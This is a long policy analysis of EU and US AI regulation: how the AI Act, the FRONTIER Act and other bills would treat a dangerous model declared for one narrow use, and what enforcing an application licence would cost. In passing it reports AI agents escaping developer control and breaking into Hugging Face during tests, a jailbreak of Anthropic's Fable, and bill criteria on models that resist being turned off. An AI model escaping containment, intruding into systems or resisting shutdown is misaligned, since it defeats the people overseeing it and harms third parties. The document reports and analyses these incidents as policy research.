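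The EU has moved closer to sector rules for some products. The omnibus exempts AI in machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also relax parts of the Act for other products, including medical devices, where the laws covering those products already protect people equally well.

### The first investigations

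Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can conduct its own evaluations of a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk had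 to answer extra questions about their duties.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins their AI agents carried out during testing that summer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

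A formal case would test how far the Act's rules for models reach. The Act exempts research, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts doubt whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. That argument is easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, than about OpenAI's unreleased research model.

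### No licence for most applications

The AI Act rarely requires a company to get permission in advance, unlike ControlAI's application licence. Providers of most systems on the Annex III list will assess their own products, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The main exception is for products such as medical devices, whose makers may need a certificate from an approved body before selling them. Providers will also have to enter most Annex III systems in the EU database, which will give officials a partial record of declared uses.

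The Act moves responsibility to the company that changes a model's purpose, and no official has to approve the change first. The recruitment agency would become a provider as soon as it offered the assistant for ranking applicants, and would have to meet the requirements before selling it. The brokerage firm that used the radiology developer's model to trade shares would have no high-risk duties, whereas ControlAI would require it to declare a new purpose and sector. The European approach avoids a queue of applications, but it works only if companies recognise their new duties or an authority discovers that they haven't.

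When one company makes both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the omnibus generally puts the AI Office in charge of both, with exceptions for some fields that have their own regulators. If another company builds the application, a national authority usually supervises it while the AI Office supervises the model. The two regulators would then have to share information to notice that a harmless-looking product used a model with dangerous abilities.

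For those abilities, the EU relies on the upper tier of model duties. The developer has to notify the Commission but can continue training while officials read the notice, whereas ControlAI's training licence would make it wait for permission.

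## Would the bills on frontier AI before Congress close the gap?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and none of the bills in Congress seems to require licences for AI applications. Between 2023 and 2025, several senators proposed licences or compulsory tests for models. The main House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, puts duties on model developers and licenses only the organisations that assess them.

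A good test for all these proposals, drawn from ControlAI's footnote, is what happens if a developer trains a dangerous general-purpose model and declares one narrow use for it. The radiology developer in the earlier examples used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the bills start at 10²⁶, so they would not apply to its model whatever use the developer declared. Suppose the developer trains a successor with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that is even better at finding flaws in software, and again offers it only for drafting radiology reports.

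### Senate proposals to license models

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test their models before release, govern their data and report harmful incidents.

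A developer could therefore need a licence because its model had a high-risk use, but it could not avoid one by limiting a general-purpose model to a narrow use. The radiology developer would need a licence even if it sold only the radiology tool. However, the framework was only an outline and did not define "sophisticated".

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed licensing frontier models to guard only against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. A federal body would evaluate each model before release and decide how widely the developer could share it. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers. The radiology developer could perhaps have supplied hospitals under such a licence without selling the model to the public. The regulator would have based the limit on its evaluation of the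 model, so describing the product as harmless would not have helped the developer much.

The group's bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, gave the work to a new office in the Commerce Department. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and available to US users, if they were general-purpose or designed for outputs about biology, chemistry, nuclear development or hacking. As in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a declared purpose could bring a model under the bill but not exempt it. The senators introduced the bill in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

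In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, whatever the model is for. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the programme as pre-market approval, which slightly overstates it. To release a model, a developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over what the department asks for, but the bill sets no standard that the model must meet. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, based on the test results.

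Under this bill, the radiology developer would have to submit its whole model for testing. The government might well find that the model could hack, but Congress would still have to decide what officials could do about it.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, the leading advocate in Congress of regulating AI by sector, is also the lead sponsor of its main bill on models. On 4 June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its subjects ranged from frontier models to school curricula and data-centre cooling.

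The frontier model section of the draft Great American AI Act borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and organisations licensed by CAISI would check twice a year that the plan was adequate and that the developer followed it. These duties would expire after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

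As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena reports that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules on frontier models became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July.

The new version was stricter than the draft in some ways. It added a power to suspend models, counted help with cyber weapons as a catastrophic risk, and removed the expiry date for developers' duties. But it dropped a duty to report any failure of a model's safeguards.

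### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started to. It then adds duties according to the company's size, which makes it partly an entity-based law. Both money tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
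|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk plan, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

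Each year, an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own plan. A licensed organisation, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the developer's plan, management and safeguards are good enough. This organisation must report at least every six months and look at how the developer uses models internally as well as what it sells.

To get a licence, such an organisation has to show a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence if its methods become obsolete or if models it passed turn out to be too dangerous. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

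That flexibility is useful in a field where tests go out of date within months. The weak point is that each developer hires its own assessor. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and orders the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the assessors are still independent. It also protects assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for careless work is the loss of the licence.

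Assessors judge a developer's safeguards acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A narrow declaration could therefore put the radiology developer at a disadvantage, because a model that only drafts radiology reports has fewer benefits to weigh against the danger that it helps someone attack a power grid.

An assessor can recommend changes but can't stop a release. No developer would have to hire an assessor before about July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the Commerce Department took the full 180 days to write its licensing rules.

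### What a narrow declaration would change

The bill would require a frontier developer to publish a model's intended use and any general restrictions before releasing it, and would prohibit the developer from knowingly giving a false impression of either. Unlike ControlAI's American brief, the bill sets a penalty for doing so, of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

The declaration has little effect on the developer's other duties. If the radiology developer is in the large tier, its risk plan must cover all its frontier models and assess whether each has abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The developer can't leave out hacking, even if it sells only to hospitals. For a company of that size, the FRONTIER Act therefore deals with the most dangerous part of ControlAI's scenario.

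A smaller developer can avoid assessing risks more easily. It must publish an intended use, but it has to describe only the risk assessments it made under a risk plan, and companies below the large tier don't need a plan. It could truthfully report that its model is for radiology and include no risk assessment. California's SB 1047 combined the same computation threshold with a training cost of $100 million, which suggests that a company could train such a model and still spend well under $1 billion in three years.

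Under the money tests, a laboratory that spent $10 billion on research but sold nothing would have only the basic duties, because both higher tiers require revenue. Most of the basic duties begin when a developer releases a model, so a laboratory that kept its model to itself would have to do little more than report serious incidents.

The Under Secretary could do nothing about a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, such as the radiology developer's original model. The bill instructs officials to set thresholds that cover the models and companies that pose catastrophic risks, and to consider improvements in algorithms in doing so. But it lets them only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms usually reduce the computation a model of a given ability needs, which is a reason to lower the computation threshold.

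The companies that build on a model mostly have no duties. If a brokerage firm bought the radiology developer's model to trade shares, neither company would have to tell the Under Secretary. The developer would need to publish a new report only after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how it offers the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include publishing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model. A developer that went from offering its model in one radiology tool to offering general access might have to report again, depending on criteria the Under Secretary would write, but it would not have to wait for an answer.

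Fine-tuning by a customer is a harder case. The bill counts the original training run and later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, but it isn't clear whether the customer must count the original developer's computation as well as its own. Suppose a hospital software company fine-tunes the successor model with 10²² operations. If the original training counts, the total is more than 10²⁶, so the company might be a frontier developer and have to publish its own report. If only the company's own computation counts, it has no duties, no matter how good at hacking the model has become.

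### Suspending a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means that the model contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

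- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one ends. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by finding that the danger still exists. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can lead to up to ten years in prison.

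An order can cover particular customers or purposes. The Secretary could therefore let hospitals keep using the radiology tool while stopping all other sales of the model. This is the closest the bill comes to an application licence, though every use is lawful until the Secretary forbids it.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. That would stop the developer from avoiding the order by making a small change to the model. It might not stop a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

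The Hugging Face break-in shows that the bill's duty to report covers much less serious incidents than the Secretary's power to act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers must report most types of incident even if no one was hurt. Loss of control over a frontier model is enough. If OpenAI's models were above the threshold, the company would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. California's SB 53 would require a report only after a death or injury. But the Secretary could have suspended the models only after finding that they threatened something much worse than code theft.

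### How Obernolte's two plans fit together

Obernolte doesn't seem to have publicly explained how a bill on models fits his argument that risk depends on context. When he introduced the FRONTIER Act, he said it concentrated on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to his office's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

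The two positions conflict less than they seem to. His House task force wanted Congress to find harms that no existing agency covered and deal with them one at a time. Help with a biological weapon and the escape of an AI agent during a test are both such harms. The bill leaves misread X-rays and bad loan decisions to the agencies that already handle them, and it partly protects those agencies' ordinary powers. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe only through a suspension order, but the FDA could still refuse a radiology tool that missed tumours.

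The June draft included the missing connection, a version of Obernolte's hub. It would have written CAISI into law and required it to produce resources that other agencies could use to evaluate AI. CAISI would have met with those agencies and companies twice a year and tried to speed up national standards for fields such as health care and agriculture. It would also have licensed the assessors and analysed their reports. CAISI would therefore have known both which models were dangerous and which agencies were about to see products built on them.

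The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs, giving the licensing and the reports to the new Under Secretary without mentioning CAISI or the sector agencies. The Under Secretary must limit incident reports to staff with a specific need to see them. State attorneys general can sign up to receive many of the reports, but the FDA has no equivalent right. The FDA could read the public version of an assessment on the developer's website, after the developer had removed trade secrets and security details.

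If the radiology developer's assessor found that the model was good at hacking, the FDA might therefore review the radiology tool without knowing about that finding. Congress could fix this with one sentence requiring the Under Secretary to pass relevant findings to the agency responsible for a declared use.

### What the states could still regulate

Both versions of the House plan would override some state laws on how companies develop models and leave the states free to regulate how people use them. Obernolte divides responsibility between the Commerce Department and the sector agencies in much the same way.

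For three years, the June draft would have preempted, or overridden, any state law that specifically regulated what a developer does before releasing a model. Trahan's office said this would cover a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but only where these concern catastrophic risk. The California law would probably survive, but the preemption would have no end date.

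According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the targets are frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still apply general laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, protect children from AI, and regulate companies that only deploy it. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health over acne prescriptions, for instance, should not be affected, because it concerns a use of AI.

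A state that liked ControlAI's scheme could probably adopt only half of it. The bill would bar states from trying to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. A state might still be able to license companies that use someone else's model in medicine or finance, because the licence would regulate use. The scheme's review of fine-tuned models would be in doubt, since a company that fine-tunes a model may itself count as a developer.

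Preemption has become the bill's biggest political problem. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which has no three-year limit. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, replied that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small firms. That argument applies better to rules on chatbots and online safety than to this bill, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

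On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then require more of developers than Congress does.

### Blocking, switching off or banning models

Senate leaders have been working on a bill of their own. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

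A power to block a release would come closer to a licence than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do, depending on how much proof the government needed. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should test the models. They had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether a narrow intended use would count in a developer's favour. For example, a developer accused of carelessness might argue that it intended its model only for radiology and could not have foreseen a cyberattack.

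The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

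Under this bill, selling a model for only a narrow use could help a developer avoid its requirements. If the radiology developer sold its model only as a tool for hospitals and earned $200 million a year, the bill would not apply, even though the model would be just as good at hacking as one that earned billions. The bill also leaves out incidents during safety tests and systems that a company doesn't offer to anyone else, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which made shutdown powers seem urgent.

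The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, takes no account of declared uses. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. A summary of the plan quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate people. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists more specific criteria, including the ability to break into secured computer systems and to keep running when a person tries to turn it off.

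The radiology developer's model might meet the criterion on computer systems. If meeting one criterion were enough to make a model a superintelligence, the ban would cover models that companies already have, and a promise to sell only to hospitals would make no difference.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require assessors to have a licence, and that the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to change that wording. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

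Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and he wants the government to have the power to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of these duties would apply before a product existed, so a developer could not avoid them by describing its product narrowly.

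### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with her new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would protect stronger state laws, require more incident reports, and add audits for AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement.

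The present Congress ends in early January, and Lieu wants his bill passed before then because bills that have not passed will lapse. Republicans will still hold the White House, and in September President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A Democratic bill would need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

The table shows how each proposal would treat the radiology developer's successor model, and what had become of the proposal by early December:

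| Proposal | Effect of declaring only radiology | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | None: a general-purpose model needs a licence | Outline only |
| Romney group's bill (2024) | None: the model is covered by its size and generality | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | None: the model goes through federal testing | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
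| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Little for large developers, but small ones can publish a report with no risk assessment | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate draft (2026) | Unknown | No published text |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | The model escapes if its sales stay below $500 million a year | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | None, if the model meets the definition | Introduced in both houses |

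### What an application licence would add

Under the FRONTIER Act, the model developer would provide one statement of purpose for the whole model, while ControlAI's application licence would require one from each company that builds on the model. If a brokerage firm started trading with a model first sold for radiology, the government would find out only under the licence.

Knowing this would be most useful to the sector agencies. A financial regulator could ask the brokerage firm, before anything went wrong, how it supervised the trades. Knowing this would add little protection against hacking, a risk the FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to examine in the model itself.

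Congress could get much of the benefit of licensing applications without requiring licences. It could require companies that build products on frontier models to register each use, and require the Commerce Department to send each entry to the right agency. Companies would not have to wait for approval unless their sector already required it. The register would not record changes to the model, so Congress would also need to decide who must test a frontier model after a customer fine-tunes it.

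## Could an application licence be enforced, and at what cost?

Under an application licence, officials would have to record what companies declare, decide on each declaration before the product went on sale, and then notice if the company used the model for something else. A register of AI applications would require only the first step. How hard licensing would be depends first on how many applications there are, and there seems to be no reliable count.

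### How many applications?

Existing regulatory systems handle very different numbers of cases. The FDA has authorised about 1,600 AI devices in three decades, and the EPA received 55 notices of significant new uses in five years. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees more than three million radio licences. The number of AI licences would depend heavily on whether the law covered only products on sale or also every hospital that writes its own instructions for a chatbot.

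Suppose a full review takes 40 hours of staff time and a reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on reviews. Each reviewer can then finish 40 a year, and the regulator would need this many:

| Applications a year | Reviewers if officials examine every one | Reviewers if 95 percent get automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 1,250 |

Forty hours is probably too little to test a modified model for hacking. Even so, these numbers aren't impossible for a country with more than 60,000 bank examiners. But a new agency with a few hundred staff could keep up only by approving nearly everything automatically.

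ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that are "substantially similar" to a licensed one. Software could confirm that the applicant exists, that the underlying model has a licence, and that the declared purpose and sector match an earlier approval, but not that the declaration is true. For most products, the licence would therefore work like a register backed by penalties, and officials would have to find false declarations through audits.

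Suppose officials audit 2 percent of the 95,000 automatic approvals each year, and an audit always exposes a false declaration. The 1,900 audits, at 40 hours each, would require another 48 reviewers. A company that gains $1 million by lying would have a one-in-fifty chance of being audited, so the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make the lie unprofitable. If officials audited a fifth of the riskiest applications, such as those connected to laboratory equipment, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough for that group. Congress would have to write such fines into the law.

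Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings piece and chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, describes a way to regulate many products without licensing each user. Any device that emits a radio signal, even a toy such as Tickle Me Elmo, must meet the FCC's technical standards, but the child who plays with the toy needs no licence. An AI regulator could likewise set a standard for letter-drafting tools and review only unusual applications. Wheeler opposes relying on licences and wants a new federal agency to enforce standards of behaviour for all AI, whatever the model's size.

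### The restrictions of June 2026

The best evidence about how approval works in practice comes from June 2026, when the US government tried three ways to control the release of frontier models.

The first was the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to one for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

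Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The two models have the same underlying technology. Anthropic offered Fable to the public and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners.

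The government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that supposedly gave users the abilities of Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

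Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The three measures differed in what they restricted and on what authority:

| Measure | What it restricted | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Nothing directly: early access for the government is voluntary | The president's existing powers, with no power to license | Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but kept it confidential |
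| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Two named models, for foreign nationals | Export control law | Commerce exempted selected users of Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June |
| Request to OpenAI, June | One family of models, for everyone except selected partners | None needed, because OpenAI agreed | The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July |

None of these measures depended on what a customer wanted to do with the model. The partial exemption for Mythos, for instance, applied to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press.

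The controls on Anthropic ended through negotiation. In a letter quoted in Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and future releases. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

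Fable and Mythos are also the closest real case to an application licence, because Anthropic had put one model into two products with different limits. The government was reportedly concerned that the limits on the public product had failed. An application licence would face the same difficulty, since a narrow product built on a dangerous model is only as safe as the barrier that keeps users from the model's other abilities. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make that barrier perfect.

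### What usage records can show

The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that export controls need physical chokepoints, and that inspectors can't track software by serial number as they do goods. The objection is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. Anthropic, for example, received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and had disabled both models for every customer by midnight.

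The government asked Anthropic to exclude only foreign nationals, but the company couldn't reliably identify them, so it had to exclude everyone. An application licence would require companies to determine why someone is asking a model a question. That is even harder than determining nationality, because no equivalent of a passport records a person's purpose.

A developer that keeps its customers' requests can still use them to detect some dangerous uses, without a regulator reading them. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that it lost goodwill with customers as a result. In September the company reported that it had shut down several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models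 remains hidden*.

They can also reveal an obvious mismatch with a declaration. If the hospital product in the earlier examples suddenly sent thousands of questions about share prices, its model developer could see the change. Each licensed application would need its own account with the model developer. If a company could send requests from its radiology tool and its trading program through the same account, nobody could match the requests to declarations.

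The records would be much less useful for requests about software flaws, because they show what the user asked for but not what the user did with the answer. A security engineer who wants to repair a program and a thief who wants to break into it can send the model the same code and the same question. The dispute over Fable was about this kind of request. Officials saw it as a route to dangerous abilities, while Anthropic saw it as work that defenders do every day.

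How long records are kept also limits what an auditor can check. An auditor who arrives once a year and finds 30 days of records can check about 8 percent of the year. Longer retention would help the auditor but would also leave more patient conversations and company secrets for someone to steal. The regulator could ask for monthly counts of requests by subject, which would expose less private information. But the model developer would compile those counts, and it earns money from the traffic, so an outside auditor would still need to check a sample of the conversations.

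### Models beyond the regulator's reach

All of this assumes that the model developer hosts the model. If the developer publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no records to check.

Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down an unlicensed station run from a Brooklyn attic with an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter. He expects "pirate AI" because people can download capable models for free and modify them. If anything, unlicensed AI would be harder to detect than pirate radio. A pirate station has to broadcast a signal, which the FCC can trace with its vehicles, but someone running a model on a private computer need not transmit anything.

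An application licence could be useful even if some people evaded it. Hospitals, banks and insurers buy from companies they can identify, and they could refuse to buy an unlicensed product. The licence could therefore cover much of the ordinary commercial market even if anyone could download a model's weights. It would offer almost no protection against someone who downloaded a model to plan an attack, because that person isn't selling a product.

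An application licence might also miss products built on foreign models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* includes the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among developers of frontier models. A company that trained a model in China would not need an American training licence. ControlAI's application licence covers products built on a licensed model, so an American firm could argue that a product built on the Chinese model needed no licence. Congress could close that loophole by covering every model above the computation threshold, wherever it was trained. But the regulator would then need to know how much computation a foreign company had used, and the company would have no duty to disclose this.

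The same weakness affects capable models trained below the threshold. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with one below ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The executive order avoids this by using tests instead of a FLOP count, so the NSA could designate a small model that was good enough at hacking. But the tests cover only hacking, and someone has to bring the model to the government first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers stay away, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short.

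Use inside the developer's own company is a different problem, because the regulator knows which company to inspect. Congress could define internal use as an application, but a developer's engineers may give a model thousands of different tasks a week, and the regulator would learn very little from a declaration broad enough to cover them all. Putting conditions on internal use into the training licence would be simpler.

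### Delay and duplicate approvals

Companies care a great deal about even short reviews. A draft of the executive order included a request for up to 90 days of early access, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the final version cut this to 30 after industry representatives complained that the longer period would slow product releases. OpenAI's limited preview began on 26 June, and the government cleared a wider launch 12 days later. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for almost three weeks.

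Each of these delays affected one developer's newest models. An application licence could delay every new product and every significant modification, including those of companies with nothing else to sell. A start-up that spends $200,000 a month would spend $600,000 during a three-month wait for approval, before making its first sale. A large developer can usually keep selling its existing products while it waits.

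Some companies would also need two approvals. If the FDA took five months to review the radiology tool and the AI regulator took three, the developer would wait eight months if the reviews ran one after the other, but five if they ran at the same time. The reviews need not overlap in content, because the FDA would examine whether the tool reads X-rays well and the AI regulator could examine whether a modified model had become better at hacking. Congress could require both agencies to review a single application at the same time.

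### Who benefits from a licence?

Wheeler thinks licences would enrich the companies that already lead the market. He notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith both endorsed licensing, and that the FCC's radio licences came to protect the holders' business interests more than the public. He says the holders gained economic power from their licences, then used it to weaken the conditions attached to them.

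That history is a fair warning about lobbying, but the comparison is imperfect because the FCC has to turn some applicants away, since two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. An AI regulator could license any number of radiology tools. Wheeler also argues that free models would make licensing impractical because anyone could use them. If he is right, the licence would be a weaker barrier to competition than he fears, although hospitals might still insist on a licensed product.

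The rule on automatic approval also affects competition. If a company may compare its new product only with its own earlier licences, OpenAI could soon have dozens to rely on, while a newcomer would have none and would face a full review each time. If a company may rely on anyone's licence, the first firm to enter a field pays for the review and its competitors can then get licences for almost nothing. The regulator could use a fee to spread the cost among them.

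Researchers could face costs even if they never sold anything. A graduate student who fine-tunes a large model and publishes the result might count as building an application, depending on the definition. Congress could exempt research until someone offered the model to the public or connected it to outside systems. A blanket exemption for research would be risky, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was meant to be contained.

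### Weights, algorithms and outputs

A licence also has to survive in court. Mark and Scher examine how American judges might treat a law that requires approval to train or release a model. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and they conclude that the protection probably differs for the three parts of an AI system:

- **Weights** are probably not protected. They are numbers that instruct a machine, and engineers don't use them to explain ideas to one another.
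- **Training and inference algorithms** probably are protected, because people write them as text, read them and discuss them. The case is stronger in a university than in a company.
- **Outputs** are probably protected as the speech of the person using the model, but not as speech by the model itself.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on these questions. Mark and Scher rely heavily on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, which isn't binding precedent.

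A court could uphold the law even if it decided that a licence restricted speech. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat licensing as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Such a requirement is generally lawful if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. Congress would still have to set those standards for an application licence.

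Judges would also ask whether the law depended on the content of speech. If it singled out certain subjects, it would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a standard few laws meet. Otherwise it would need only a substantial connection to an important interest. Courts could apply either standard to safety tests, because a tester who checks for bioweapon instructions has to look at the content of the answers. Mark and Scher think a court could find the stricter standard met for biological weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without proof that the groups in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States.

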